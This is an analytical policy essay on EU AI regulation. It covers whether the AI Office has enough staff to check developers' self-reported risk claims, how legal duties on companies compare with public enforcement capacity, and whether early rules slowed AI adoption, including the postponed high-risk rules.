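The EU's national authorities are good evidence for the view that rules mean little without staff to enforce them. A company can ignore a duty fairly safely if the state has not decided who enforces it. The AI Office is in a less extreme position, but a developer may send it hundreds of pages on a model's risks, and it needs staff who can notice what is missing. According to an open letter that Uuk summarizes, the most demanding duties depend largely on what companies report about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

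The opposing view is that a legal duty makes companies build capacity at their own expense. Snap's new risk assessment and OpenAI's changes in Italy support this. In both cases, the regulator needed only enough expertise to see that the first version was inadequate. Similarly, a tax office audits some returns and leaves the bookkeeping to taxpayers. If the AI Office assigned its 38 safety specialists to six leading developers, it would have about six for each, which could be enough to question a company's tests but not to repeat them all.

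Legal duties on companies work only if companies expect someone to check. They also leave the knowledge inside the company, which can be a problem when a minister needs independent advice during a crisis. Such duties can help a small public staff do more, particularly if a testing institute helps with difficult cases, but they can't replace that staff.

Another objection is that early rules slow AI adoption. This worry helped delay the EU's high-risk rules, and it has some basis, because a small firm may wait to buy a system until it knows what the law will require. The study of 42 countries found that AI patents fell after new rules, but this adds little support because patents do not measure adoption.

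The high-risk rules had not yet taken effect, so they could have slowed adoption only because people expected them. Repeated changes to the timetable may have added to that effect. China required assessments before launch and still recorded hundreds of new services, but nobody knows how many there would have been without the rule. Of the six governments that answered EUROSAI's question on the Act, two saw a benefit in common rules and a firmer legal basis, and one feared that countries that failed to meet the requirements would face barriers to the market.

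The burden on businesses also depends on which rules a government chooses. Duties for the few companies that train frontier models place little direct burden on a bakery that uses a chatbot to answer customers, whereas rules for high-risk uses can affect thousands of ordinary firms. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses but kept the duties for frontier developers on schedule, so it could reduce the burden on firms that use AI while keeping its power over the most capable models.
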